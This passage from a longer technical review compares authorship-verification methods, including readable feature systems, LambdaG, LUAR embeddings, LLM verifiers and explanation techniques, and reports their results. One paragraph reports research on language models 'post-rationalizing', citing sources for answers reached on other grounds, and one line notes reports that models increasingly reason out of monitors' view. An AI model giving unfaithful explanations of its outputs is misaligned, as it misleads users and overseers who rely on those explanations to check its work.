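Some systems use a threshold instead. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) sets the threshold for LUAR at the median distance across all training pairs. Different training data could therefore reverse the verdict on the same two texts, even with the same embeddings.

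### Repeating a calculation that nobody can read

The calculation can still be checked. Hugging Face's *LUAR-MUD* page offers one version of LUAR for download, with a dated history of changes, so an expert can name the exact version and the other side can run it on the same letters. The result should be the same apart from tiny rounding differences. The file of weights is 330 megabytes, or roughly 80 million numbers if each takes four bytes. A person would need about 13 years to read them at five seconds each, but running the model takes far less time.

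The expert must record which version of LUAR was used, because *STEB* tests two with different weights. The expert must also record how the program handled long texts. When Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti cut off texts at a fixed length in a multilingual test, the MSR model came first. When they divided the same texts into chunks and averaged the vectors, two other models did best. With these details recorded, an outsider can change the apostrophes in one letter, run the model again and see how much the score changes.

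The network's output is less readable, but it can capture habits that nobody has defined. For example, one writer might put a comma before *but* in long sentences and omit it in short ones, while another does the opposite. Their overall rates of commas and of *but*, and their average sentence lengths, could be identical, so a model with only those features could not separate them. A transformer could, because its vector for *but* can reflect both the comma before it and the length of the sentence. A developer who noticed the habit could define it as a feature, but Gram2Vec's 680 features alone form about 231,000 pairs to consider.

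## How much accuracy readable features cost

A network that detects when a writer puts a comma before *but* should make fewer mistakes than a program that only counts commas, though how many fewer depends greatly on how the comparison is set up. Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow found a wide gap when they demonstrated Gram2Vec, which uses readable grammatical features. They compared query authors with candidate authors across several genres, using cosine similarity, and measured an equal error rate of 27.6% for Gram2Vec and 15.5% for LUAR, which uses learned embeddings.

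A weighted combination of the two scores had an error rate of 15.1%. The paper takes this as a sign that Gram2Vec captures something about style that LUAR misses, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs, and in a small test a 0.4-point improvement could easily be chance. It also doesn't explain how the weights were chosen.

### An untrained method against a trained one

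The two systems in this comparison differ in training as well as readability. Each of Gram2Vec's numbers measures a named feature, unlike LUAR's, but LUAR also learned from a million Reddit users which differences tend to separate authors. Gram2Vec had no such training, and its cosine gives equal weight to all 680 z-scores, including 324 for tag pairs, whether or not tag pairs are good evidence of authorship.

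An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a text scores 1 on commas, 1 on passives and 6 on *yours*, because the writer used that word once. Another text by the same person scores 1, 1 and −0.2. The cosine similarity between them is only 0.09, because the difference on *yours* outweighs the two matching habits. If training had reduced the weight of *yours* because it was poor evidence, dividing its scores by ten, the cosine would be 0.91 and the features would be just as readable.

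Training both kinds of system on the same pairs would show how much readability alone reduces accuracy. The readable system could, for instance, be a logistic regression fitted to the differences between Gram2Vec features. Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow report no such test, so their figures don't show how much of the 12-point gap comes from the features and how much from the lack of training.

### Seven systems on the same Japanese blogs

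Ghatpande and colleagues' study of Japanese blogs allows a closer comparison because they tested all seven systems on the same texts. They took two posts by each of 2,287 bloggers and cut every post to about 1,000 characters. They then split the bloggers into five batches and ran five experiments, changing each batch's role every time. In each experiment, they used two batches to train the neural networks, one to check the training, one to calibrate the scores and one for the test.

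Both embedding systems used RoBERTa, one dividing the text into words and the other into characters. The other five counted features, and one of these counted types of character, since Japanese writers can often choose between scripts for the same word. The table gives each system's log-likelihood-ratio cost, using the number of features that worked best where the researchers tried several. Lower is better, and a value of 1 means the system gives no information.

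| System | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.388 |
| Character pairs (500) | 0.471 |
| Character embeddings | 0.540 |
| Part-of-speech pairs (500) | 0.542 |
| Function words (125) | 0.630 |
| Commas with the preceding character (40) | 0.814 |
| Character types | 0.841 |
| *Best combination of counted features* | 0.440 |
| *Both embeddings* | 0.362 |
| *Best combination of both kinds* | 0.325 |

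A logistic regression combines the systems' scores, with one weight for each. The best combination without embeddings uses character pairs, part-of-speech pairs and commas. Its equal error rate is 11.8%, against 10.4% for the two embeddings together. That is 14 extra mistakes of each kind per 1,000 pairs, compared with 121 in the Gram2Vec demonstration.

However, character pairs, the best of the counted features, are also among the hardest to interpret. Function words and commas, which an expert could explain to a jury more easily, do much worse on their own. Using only features that a lay reader would recognise may lower accuracy considerably more than the 14 mistakes suggest.

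The best mixed system combines character pairs, commas and character types with both embeddings, and has an error rate of 9.3%. Most of the benefit comes from very few of these parts, since word embeddings plus character pairs already reach a Cllr of 0.346, which is better than the two embeddings together. This is stronger evidence than the Gram2Vec demonstration that adding simple counts to a network can help. The counts may have helped partly because the character network was weak, as it could process only 500 tokens, about half of each post.

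The systems differ more in their largest errors than in their averages. For one same-author pair, the combination of counted features gave a likelihood ratio of about 32,000 to 1 against a common author. The worst such ratio was about 3,100 to 1 for the two embeddings and 250 to 1 for the mixed system. The counted features also produced the most extreme correct answer, a ratio of about 10⁶².

Ghatpande and colleagues consider even the mixed system's maximum, about 10²⁸, implausibly large because it exceeds what DNA evidence typically gives. The pair of posts that produced it came from someone who often types several commas in a row. A reader can easily see why the posts match, but nobody could defend the number in court. Overlapping character pairs may have contributed to it, because they can count the same habit several times.

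The networks had a training advantage here too, because they learned from labelled posts by about 915 authors in each experiment. The probability model behind the counted features accounts for how common each feature is, but it was not trained to separate authors before calibration. The difference between 0.440 and 0.362 is therefore also not due only to readability.

### How LambdaG compares two grammars

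LambdaG, which scored the German video transcripts described earlier, needs very little training on labelled pairs. The April 2026 version of *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* describes the method, which starts by masking the topic with POSNoise. This turns *If they actually censor anything is another question* into *If they B V anything is another N*, where B stands for an adverb, V for a verb and N for a noun.

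LambdaG then builds a model of the candidate's grammar from their known writing. The model estimates the probability of each token from up to nine tokens before it in the same sentence. For sequences that the candidate never used, it falls back on shorter ones, so that no token has a probability of zero.

The program also builds 100 models of other people's grammar. Each uses a random sample of sentences from a reference corpus, with as many sentences as the candidate's known writing contains. The score of a token *t* in the disputed text is

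λ(*t*) = average of ln [*P*(*t* | candidate's model) / *P*(*t* | reference model)]

where the average runs over the reference models and every probability depends on the preceding tokens.

Suppose the candidate's model gives *cant*, without an apostrophe, a probability of 0.20 after *so i*, and two reference models give it 0.02 and 0.05. The logarithms of the two ratios are 2.30 and 1.39, and the token's score is their average, 1.84. In the phrase *of the*, the word *the* would score close to zero because it is about equally probable under all the models. The score therefore reflects typicality, which a model built only on differences leaves out.

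LambdaG adds up the token scores to get a score for the text, then uses a logistic regression with that score as its only input to compute a likelihood ratio. The shift and scale of this regression are the only parameters LambdaG learns from labelled pairs.

Because the total is a sum of each token's contribution, the program can rank the sentences of a disputed text and shade the tokens that contributed most. In one restaurant review, it shades *cant* where it follows *so* and a pronoun, a sequence that only one other author in the collection uses. In a chat log, it picks out *she didn't* at the start of a message, an ordinary phrase that few human readers would have noticed. Only two other authors in that collection use the phrase, and neither begins a sentence with it. The topic is an unlikely explanation, since *she* occurs 417 times in the collection.

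The shading can mislead, though. A token turns red if its score is well above the document's average, so a text by somebody else would also have red tokens. Tokens that count against the candidate get no colour. An expert should therefore show the token scores as well as the colours.

The analyst also has to work out why a token is red by looking up similar passages. In one post from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the developers found three constructions, and only one of 189 users used all three. But they chose those constructions after seeing which tokens scored highest, and a search like that might find a unique combination for almost anyone.

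### Twelve collections and seven rivals

The developers tested LambdaG on twelve collections of English texts, with 10,904 test pairs, half of them by the same author. It had seven rivals:

- The Impostors Method compares the disputed text with the candidate's writing and with texts by other people, many times over, using a different random subset of features each time.
- COAV measures how well the two texts compress together.
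- TAVeer measures distances between counts of topic-neutral words and punctuation.
- Two versions of Weerasinghe and Greenstadt's method feed feature differences into a logistic regression or a small neural network.
- ADHOMINEM and LUAR are neural networks that produce embeddings.

The developers fine-tuned the last two on masked texts and, separately, on the original wording. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the most relevant systems and the average length of the disputed texts in tokens.

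| Texts | Length | LambdaG | Logistic regression | LUAR, masked | LUAR, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 882 | 90.6 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 71.9 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 626 | 87.6 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 88.5 |
| Stack Exchange posts | 2,114 | 87.3 | 93.9 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| Scientific papers | 2,492 | 78.2 | 71.4 | 59.3 | 70.4 |
| Chat logs | 754 | 95.5 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| Forum posts | 817 | 90.9 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 87.9 |
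| Travel reviews | 252 | 76.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 167 | 76.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 74.6 |
| Film reviews | 366 | 79.6 | 61.8 | 77.1 | 82.7 |
| Blogs | 882 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 90.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 868 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 87.6 |
| News articles | 942 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 58.3 | 81.2 |
| *Average* | | 84.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 80.2 |

LambdaG came first on seven collections, second on four and third on one. Against LUAR with the original wording, it won on eight and lost on four. Comparing the two by AUC, which doesn't depend on where the developers set LUAR's threshold, gives the same winner on each collection. Some margins are too small to mean much. The Enron test has only 96 pairs, so LambdaG's 90.6% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. LambdaG's losses on film reviews and news are probably not due to chance.

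In these tests, then, a method whose score is a sum that anyone can break into its parts did at least as well as an embedding. The University of Manchester's announcement, *Back-to-basics approach can match or outperform AI in language analysis* (Stafford, 2026), makes the stronger claim that LambdaG matched or exceeded "leading AI systems" on most of the collections. "Leading" is a generous description, since ADHOMINEM dates from 2019 and LUAR from 2021, and the tests included none of the larger encoders of 2025 and 2026. LambdaG's developers also ran the tests themselves and had to adapt LUAR, which was designed for searching rather than for yes-or-no verdicts.

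A high share of correct verdicts also doesn't guarantee strong evidence. On scientific papers, LambdaG was right 78% of the time, but its calibrated likelihood ratios had a Cllr of 0.885, close to the value of 1 that means no information. On chat logs, its Cllr was lower, and so more informative, at 0.254.

### When both sides have training

The comparison on the twelve collections is also close to the missing test of a trained readable model. The logistic regression in the table was trained on pairs from each collection and used the same masked texts as one version of LUAR. Each did better on six collections, and their averages were 74.5% and 74.0%. If a trained weighted sum can be about as accurate as a trained network on the same input, a fair part of Gram2Vec's 12-point deficit may well come from its lack of training.

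Masking puts LUAR at a disadvantage because it was originally trained on ordinary text. With the original wording, LUAR beat the logistic regression on eight collections. Two of the regression's four wins were also narrow, by six pairs out of 96 on Enron emails and by three out of 280 on scientific papers.

The Stack Exchange result looks too good. Every same-author pair combines a post on statistics with one on academic life, while every different-author pair consists of two posts on statistics. The training pairs have the same pattern. The developers replaced equations with placeholders, which are presumably far more common in the statistics posts. A logistic regression could therefore have learned that a difference in how often placeholders appear means the same author. LUAR had less opportunity to learn this, because the developers fine-tuned it once on all twelve collections, and Stack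 Exchange supplied only 150 of the 6,402 training pairs. Without Stack Exchange, the averages are 72.8% for the logistic regression and 74.5% for masked LUAR.

LUAR also had much more training data. It had already learned from more than 300 million Reddit comments, while the logistic regression had between 64 and 1,776 pairs from each collection. For travel reviews, the regression had to set weights for a very large number of features using 120 pairs, and it did little better than guessing. LambdaG, which had to learn only two numbers from the same pairs, was right 76% of the time. Having so few numbers to learn seems a considerable advantage when labelled pairs are scarce, as they often are in casework.

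### Short texts, unfamiliar genres and changes of topic

Every method was less accurate on short texts. LambdaG's accuracy was 92% on Amazon reviews, whose disputed texts average 868 tokens, and about 76% on travel and Yelp reviews, whose disputed texts average 252 and 167. The logistic regression's accuracy fell much further, from 90% to near chance, though it also had fewer training pairs for the shorter reviews. LUAR with the original wording lost only about 13 points between the Amazon and Yelp collections. Using readable features may therefore reduce accuracy more when texts are short, but LambdaG shows that it doesn't have to.

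The scientific papers are the longest texts, yet LambdaG did worse on them than on chat logs a third as long, so length alone doesn't explain its results. Academic prose leaves less room for personal habits, and each author's two papers are an average of 15.6 years apart. Editors had worked on the news articles, and their changes may have hidden the reporters' style.

News is also where LUAR gained most from seeing the original wording, with accuracy rising from 58% to 81%. Some of that improvement may be topic leakage, since a reporter who covers oil for years keeps using oil terms. Some surely comes from removing the masks, which were absent from LUAR's original training. The figures don't show how much each contributed. For LambdaG, masking raised accuracy on all twelve collections, by between 0.5 and 8 points, so content words did not help it even on news.

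On Stack Exchange, where topic is misleading, LUAR was only 61% accurate with the original wording. It rejected 49 of 114 same-author pairs and accepted 39 of 114 different-author pairs, while LambdaG rejected 22 and accepted 7. A verifier that does well on news because of topic could fail badly when a suspect's known emails are about work and the disputed letter is a threat.

Readable methods can lose accuracy when their reference corpus comes from a different genre than the texts being compared. LambdaG's developers tested every collection as the reference for every other. With academic papers as the reference for chat logs, accuracy fell from 95.5% to just under 70%, but using Yelp reviews as the reference for Amazon reviews lowered it only slightly. The Impostors Method seems to be more sensitive to this mismatch. In earlier work by Oren Halvani, one of LambdaG's developers, its accuracy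 on chat logs fell from 92% to 54% when the comparison texts were business emails or academic articles. LUAR has a similar weakness, as its results with Reddit and Amazon training showed, but a user of LambdaG can simply choose a better reference corpus.

Neural networks have had no steady advantage in the PAN competitions. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* reports that a version of the Impostors Method won in 2013 and a neural language model in 2015. In 2020 ADHOMINEM came first, ahead of Weerasinghe and Greenstadt's system, which used feature differences. In 2022, when the texts included essays, emails, text messages and business memos, every entry lost to a simple baseline that compared character n-grams by cosine similarity. Untrained comparisons of this kind did badly in the Gram2Vec demonstration, but they can beat more sophisticated systems on a different test.

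### Large language models as verifiers

Large language models can verify authorship without training on labelled pairs. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* first uses a model to rewrite both texts in a neutral style. A language model then predicts the original wording of one text from its neutral version, given both versions of the other text as an example. If the example makes the original wording more probable, the two texts probably share a style. The best variant compares this probability with those obtained by using ten texts from the same collection as examples instead.

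The researchers tested it on eleven sets of texts from PAN, where many of the tasks involve deciding whether neighbouring paragraphs have the same author. With a model of 24 billion parameters, it averaged an F1 score of 0.749. The best embedding, STAR, averaged 0.702, and two versions of LUAR averaged 0.700 and 0.695. PromptAV, which prompts a model of the same size for a verdict directly, averaged 0.573.

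The method also did well on the two sets with the strictest control of topic, where it scored 0.683 and 0.687 and the best embedding scored 0.639 and 0.650. However, its ten comparison texts came from the same source as the test pairs, and such texts might not be available in a real case.

Larger models did better, with averages of 0.674 at 1 billion parameters, 0.719 at 8 billion and 0.749 at 24 billion. Today's leading models are much more capable and would probably score higher. For models of the sizes tested, training on the right kind of text still made a large difference. On PAN's 2021 fan fiction, the 24-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.835, while Kirby's trained encoder classified 98.4% of pairs correctly. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

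No system built on readable features took part, so these results don't show how much accuracy such features lose. The method's score is an average over tokens, so an expert could list how much each word contributed, as with LambdaG. With LambdaG, the expert could also trace the probability of *cant* after *so i* back to counts in the candidate's letters and the reference corpus. The language model's probability depends on billions of parameters, and there are no such counts to check.

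## Explaining an embedding after the verdict

When a score isn't based on counts that anyone can check, an expert can still use a second method, called post-hoc explanation, to try to find out what led the system to its verdict. This method may highlight words, name a few writing habits or produce a paragraph of reasons. Because it played no part in the verdict, the expert needs separate evidence that its explanation accurately describes how the system reached it, even if a jury finds the explanation convincing.

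### Credit for single words

*Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning* (Boenninghoff, Hessler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ADHOMINEM, which was later compared with LambdaG. The network was designed to show users which words mattered. It gives each word in a sentence an attention weight and takes a weighted average of the word vectors, then does the same with the sentences. The researchers multiplied each word's weight by its sentence's weight and displayed the result as a shade of red.

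The researchers examined 100 pairs of Amazon reviews. The reddest words included misspellings such as *deffinatly*, unusual abbreviations and odd punctuation, all of which interest forensic linguists. They also included many words that reflected the topic, and the last sentence of a review often had high weights for no obvious reason. When a whole sentence turned red, the researchers could not tell which of its features was responsible.

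Two of their edits show how loosely the weights relate to the distance score. In a pair of reviews by one person, they replaced *cuz* and *w/* with *because* and *with*. The weights on those words fell, but the distance between the reviews only rose from 1.66 to 1.68, well below the threshold of 2. In another same-author pair, they replaced a single *&* with *and*. The weight fell again, but the distance rose 35 times as much, from 1.60 to 2.30, which changed the verdict to "different authors". These reviews had only about 60 tokens each, so one character could matter more.

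LIME does not need access to the network's internals. It makes many copies of a text with random words deleted, records the network's score for each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the remaining words. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Authorship Attribution on Social Media* (Theofilo, Padilha and colleagues, 2022) extends LIME to delete the same units that the authorship model takes as input, and to handle short posts, which yield few different copies.

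SHAP also tests what happens when parts of the text are missing, but in principle it considers every combination. A text of 20 words has over a million combinations, so in practice the program samples them. In *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) tried several explanation methods on medieval Latin and called this sampling "only a band-aid solution".

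Habits of syntax cause a deeper problem. Suppose a verifier's score rises by 0.3 when a letter contains the passive *was sent by*, but doesn't rise if any of the three words is missing. SHAP divides the credit equally, giving 0.1 to each word. The reader sees three faintly coloured words, two of them among the most common in English, and has to guess that the passive mattered. A real habit would be spread over many clauses with different verbs, which makes the guess harder. And if the writer habitually leaves something out, such as the comma before *but*, there is no word to colour.

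### Credit for pairs of words

Crediting single words also works badly for comparisons, because *cuz* in one letter is evidence only in relation to the other letter. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) therefore divides a similarity score among pairs of tokens, one from each text. For each text, the method starts from a blank input that has zero similarity to any text, moves toward the real text in small steps, and records at each step how sensitive the embedding is to each token. The combined results form a table with a row for every token of one text and a column for every token of the other. The entries add up to the score, apart from a small error that shrinks as the steps get smaller.

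The arithmetic is faithful, but only to a modified model. The method needs a blank input with an embedding of zero and a dot product instead of the cosine, so Möller and colleagues had to change and retrain their encoders. The best modified encoder correlated slightly less well with human ratings of similarity, at 0.859 instead of 0.876. A verdict from the original encoder could therefore have a different cause. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes an approximate version for unmodified encoders.

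The table is also too large to read. In tests on pairs of sentences, the top 5% of entries added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because later entries often cancelled earlier ones. The researchers needed at least 78% of the entries to get reliably close to the score. For two letters of 400 tokens each, the table would have 160,000 entries, and 78% of those is about 125,000.

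The explanation also depends on which layer of the network the expert chooses. In one of the later layers, 38% of the entries counted against similarity, while almost none did at the output. Möller and colleagues conclude that their method shows which pairs matter but not why. They tested it only on similarity of meaning, so it is unknown how well it would work for authorship.

### Probes and the difference between presence and use

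Researchers use probes to look for writing habits rather than words. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a named feature, such as average word length, from the vectors inside a network. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about that feature.

Kulumba and colleagues used probes to investigate a large difference in performance between models that shared an encoder, training data and penalty, and differed mainly in how they compared two passages. In a search for scholarly texts by the same team of authors, the model that averaged its token vectors had a Recall@20 of 0.121, meaning that it found 12.1% of the right answers in its top 20 results. The late-interaction model, which compares tokens directly, scored 0.485.

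The probes did not support this. The researchers trained them separately for each of the encoder's 23 layers on 10,000 passages and tested them on 2,000 others. For average word length, the easiest feature to predict, the best layer had an *R*² of 0.575 in the averaging model and 0.580 in the late-interaction model. E5, an encoder trained to match texts by meaning and never on authorship, had 0.576. For the frequency of *the*, all three had 0.496. The averaging model's training on authorship had added nothing that the probe could detect, but someone who probed only that model might have reported that it had learned to recognise authors by word length.

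An embedding can encode a feature that the model doesn't use. If one coordinate of the embedding equalled the comma rate, a probe could predict that rate perfectly. But if the next layer multiplied that coordinate by zero, the comma rate would have no effect on the score.

Setzu and colleagues drew stronger conclusions from their probes, suggesting that such results show which features a network uses and which it avoids. They trained a network to attribute Latin passages to five authors. A probe distinguished letters from literary works with an F1 score of 0.979. Probes for sequences of word classes scored between 0.84 and 0.90, while one for word lengths scored only 0.49. They warn that the network may be exploiting genre.

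The genre result has another possible explanation. Pier della Vigna appears in the data mainly as a writer of letters, and Benvenuto da Imola and Pietro Alighieri as writers of literary works. A vector that identifies any of these three also reveals the genre, even if the network identified him by his grammar. Comparison with an untrained encoder, like Kulumba and colleagues' E5, would at least have shown how much the training added.

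Correlations have the same limitation. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared shifts in the embeddings of literary texts with differences in named features. The correlations were weak, mostly between 0.10 and 0.21. The highest was for names of people and places in texts by Marguerite Yourcenar. According to the paper, differences in topic may have affected such results.

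To study whether the network uses information about authorship, not just whether that information is present, Kulumba and colleagues applied patching. They replaced part of the network's internal state and observed the effect. They assembled 148 sets of three passages: a reference passage, one by the same authors and one by a different team. They ran the different team's passage through the network, replaced its token vectors at one layer with those of the same-author passage, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model then ranked the same-author passage correctly at least three quarters of the time, they judged that the information about authorship had formed by that layer. The averaging model reached this threshold at layer 10 and the late-interaction model at layer 16.

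The procedure is puzzling as described. Each layer of a transformer works only on the vectors from the layer before, so in the late-interaction model, replacing all the vectors at any layer should give almost exactly the score of the same-author passage. The results varied a good deal by layer, so the replacement was probably partial, but the description of the method does not explain how. The layer numbers therefore deserve caution, though this doesn't affect the probe results.

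Even a successful patch of this kind couldn't explain a verdict, because it swaps everything a layer encodes about a passage, from comma use to topic. It could show where in the network the authorship information is, but not which writing habits make up that information.

### Describing a text's neighbours

Another approach is to look at which known texts the network places near the disputed one. Setzu and colleagues tried this with a letter by Pier della Vigna about fighting in the Holy Land, which their network had correctly judged not to be by Dante. Among the other texts not by Dante, the nearest was a letter by Boccaccio about a stay in Naples. The network provided only the distance between the letters, so the researchers had to work out for themselves what the two had in common. They found references to religious orders and politics, which are content rather than style.

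*Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (Alshomary, Ri and colleagues, 2024) automates this step for LUAR and for a version the researchers trained further. Using 15,822 forum posts by 4,142 people, they averaged each person's embeddings and grouped similar people into clusters. One language model described the style of every post, and another shortened the descriptions. Merging similar descriptions left 1,470 style features, such as "passive voice" and "mathematical equations". The researchers characterised each cluster by the features that were unusually common in its posts. To explain a new text, they find the nearest clusters and report those clusters' features.

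They also tested whether the clusters preserve the information LUAR uses. They replaced each embedding with its cosine similarities to the cluster centres, then scored pairs of texts from these values. The new scores correlated at 0.79 with LUAR's own. The equal error rate rose by 0.03 from LUAR's 0.06, which means 30 more errors per 1,000 same-author pairs and 30 more per 1,000 different-author pairs. For the further-trained version, it rose by 0.04 from 0.02, so the cluster-based scores produced about three times as many errors as the model the clusters were meant to explain.

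The correlation of 0.79 supports the clusters but not their English descriptions, which the calculation doesn't use. Shuffling the descriptions among the clusters would leave the correlation unchanged. Readers have to judge whether the descriptions fit, and the researchers ran two studies with people, both on the further-trained version.

In the first, three people rated ten features for each of 40 new posts, without knowing that five came from the nearest cluster and five from the least similar one. A rating of 1 meant the feature did not apply, 2 that it applied somewhere, and 3 that it applied often. Features from the nearest cluster averaged 2.41 (median 3), and the others averaged 2.10 (median 2). The nearest cluster's features had the higher average for 72% of the posts, or 65% when the researchers counted only the top three features from each side. Agreement between the raters was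 only fair, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions seem to carry some information, but the least similar cluster's average of 2.10 suggests many of them are vague enough to fit almost any post.

The second study tested whether the explanations help people identify an author. Four people read a post and chose which of three other posts was by the same writer, with explanations for half of the 40 cases. The table gives the share they got right, counting only the cases where the model was right.

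| Person | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The average score rose from 0.57 to 0.77. These shares are consistent with each person judging six or seven cases in each condition, so a single answer could change a person's score by about 15 percentage points. Agreement between people who judged the same cases rose from 0.03 to 0.45, where 0 again means chance agreement. Most answers to a questionnaire described the explanations as fairly clear, compact and helpful, but missing some information.

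The improvement is hard to interpret because the table includes only cases that the model got right, and an explanation that merely hinted at the model's choice would raise accuracy in those cases too. In the 20% of cases where the model was wrong, people also chose wrongly, with or without an explanation, so the explanations did not help them catch the model's mistakes.

Alshomary, Ri and colleagues state that they did not evaluate faithfulness. Their results give a reason to doubt it, because people whose embeddings were close tended to write about similar topics, though the link with style was stronger. An explanation that lists mainly habits of style could therefore hide that a verdict depended on topic.

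### What users made of an interactive version

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), the tool mentioned earlier that highlights Gram2Vec features in a text, lets users choose which part of the embedding space to examine. It shows the authors in a case on a flat map among 2,252 other Reddit users. When the user zooms in on an area, GPT-4o describes the style that up to ten authors there share, and Gram2Vec lists their most frequent grammatical features. The map is only an approximation because it reduces hundreds of coordinates to two.

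Three graduate students tested *IXAM* on the embedding model by Wegmann and colleagues. Each did five tasks with fixed cluster descriptions and then five with *IXAM*. In each task, they saw which of three candidates the model had chosen and judged whether the choice was right. The model was right in three of every five tasks. The features the students considered relevant overlapped by 38% with *IXAM* and by 3% with the fixed descriptions. All three students rated *IXAM* as much more helpful.

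However, their judgements were no more accurate, averaging 0.87 with both systems. One student improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 0.6. With *IXAM*, the students' confidence in their own judgements averaged 4.9 out of 5 when the model was right and 3.2 when it was wrong. With the fixed descriptions, it was about 4.3 in both cases. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations of wrong predictions made less sense to the students, as they should, but the 3.2 average comes from only six judgements.

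The study's design may partly explain the rise in agreement. All three students used the fixed descriptions first, and one of the tool's developers demonstrated *IXAM* to each of them before the second half. Agreement also shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful, and Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be unfaithful.

### Reasons written by a language model

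A language model can also write out reasons for a verdict directly. If another system produced the verdict, the language model has the two texts and the verdict but not the calculation behind it. For example, LUAR might give two letters a high score because both are about rats, while a language model asked for stylistic reasons might point out that both use many semicolons. A reader can confirm that the semicolons are there, but not that they affected the score.

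The model that Ramnath and colleagues trained produces both the verdict and the reasons, but its reasons could still be unfaithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) studied a related problem, "post-rationalization", in Command-R+, a language model that answers questions and cites supporting documents. A model post-rationalizes when it settles on an answer without regard to the documents and then finds one to cite. The researchers treated it as a sign of this if the model cited a document that only happened to contain the words of its earlier answer, such as "Emperor penguin". They found evidence of the behaviour and suspect that it is common. A language model could similarly decide from their topic that two texts have the same author, then list shared punctuation as the reason.

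In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders try to extract nameable features from the vectors themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a vector **x** into a new list of numbers **h**, and then rebuilds the vector from that list as closely as it can. Training minimises

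‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ|*h*ⱼ|

where **x̂** is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the list. As *Position* (2025) explains, the list can be longer than the original vector, but only a few of its entries can be non-zero for any one input. The extra length matters because a network may store more features than it has coordinates, according to the hypothesis that *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) adopts in applying the method to embeddings for document search.

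The penalty also helps with the rotation problem, because the absolute values add up to 1 for the vector (1, 0) but to about 1.4 for its rotated version (0.71, 0.71). A sparse autoencoder therefore favours axes on which most entries are zero. Such an axis often corresponds to something a person can name, though this isn't guaranteed.

The best evidence relevant to authorship so far comes from detecting text written by AI. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, took vectors from four layers of a language model with about two billion parameters and ran sparse autoencoders on them. A second language model was given passages where a feature was active and wrote a short description of the feature. To check each description, they had the same model use it to predict how active the feature would be in 50 documents. They kept features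 whose predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.7 or higher. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then used the remaining features to reach a verdict. The table gives AUCs for text similar to the training data and for a separate test set.

| Detector | Similar text | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Gram2Vec with logistic regression | 0.819 | 0.777 |
| Neural detector | 0.998 | 0.856 |
| Sparse features from the neural detector | 0.992 | 0.824 |
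| Sparse features from the original language model | 0.969 | 0.953 |

The sparse features kept nearly all the neural detector's accuracy on familiar text, and those from the original language model did much better than the detector on the separate test. The features also showed what the detectors relied on. In a collection of peer reviews, one important feature was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 11 human reviews and 54,293 GPT-4o reviews. A developer can then decide whether this is a fair sign of AI writing or a quirk of the collection.

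The logistic regression replaces the neural detector instead of explaining it, so its contributions are exact, as in the four-feature example. However, the feature descriptions may not be accurate. A feature might respond to *Tom* only when it follows *Hello*, but if *Tom* never appears anywhere else in the data, the feature will be described simply as "the word *Tom*" and the description will pass the check. When Dugan and colleagues informally turned some descriptions into search rules, about half were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

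Authorship verification would probably be harder. AI texts share many habits, so one list of features can serve for all of them, but a verifier has to detect whatever is unusual about a writer who was not in its training data. It would also have to compare the features of two texts, which raises the same questions about similarity and typicality as logistic regression did.

### Changing the text and watching the score

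One can test whether an explanation is faithful by editing only the feature it names and checking whether the score changes as predicted. Boenninghoff and colleagues did this by hand, replacing *&* with *and*, and *IXAM* suggests such a test as a next step for its tool.

Dugan and colleagues did this on a large scale. They took 500 human and 500 AI documents from each of two collections and had a language model rewrite the text to remove one active feature at a time. If the descriptions were perfectly faithful and the edits perfectly clean, each edit would change the log-odds by exactly the feature's contribution. In the peer reviews, the change had the predicted direction for 89% to 99% of features, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.69 and 0.81. In the more varied collection, the direction was right for 60% to 81% of features, and the correlation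 was between 0.36 and 0.62. This is far better evidence than a survey of users, although 60% is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

Some of the errors may come from the edits. In one version of the detector, removing a feature shifted that feature by 0.25 on a standardised scale and the other features by 0.22. *GENIE* (2026), which measures how novel a piece of writing is, states that an edit should ideally leave every feature except the target unchanged, but its own edits could not always do this. For example, changing a story's plot or perspective also changed other features.

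The same would happen with grammar. Changing *The letter was sent by the clerk* to *The clerk sent the letter* removes a passive, but it also removes *was* and *by* and changes the tag pairs and sentence length. Even deleting one comma raises the rates of all the other punctuation marks in Gram2Vec, because the rates must add up to 1. An expert can hold the other counts fixed but not the other rates, and should report what else changed.

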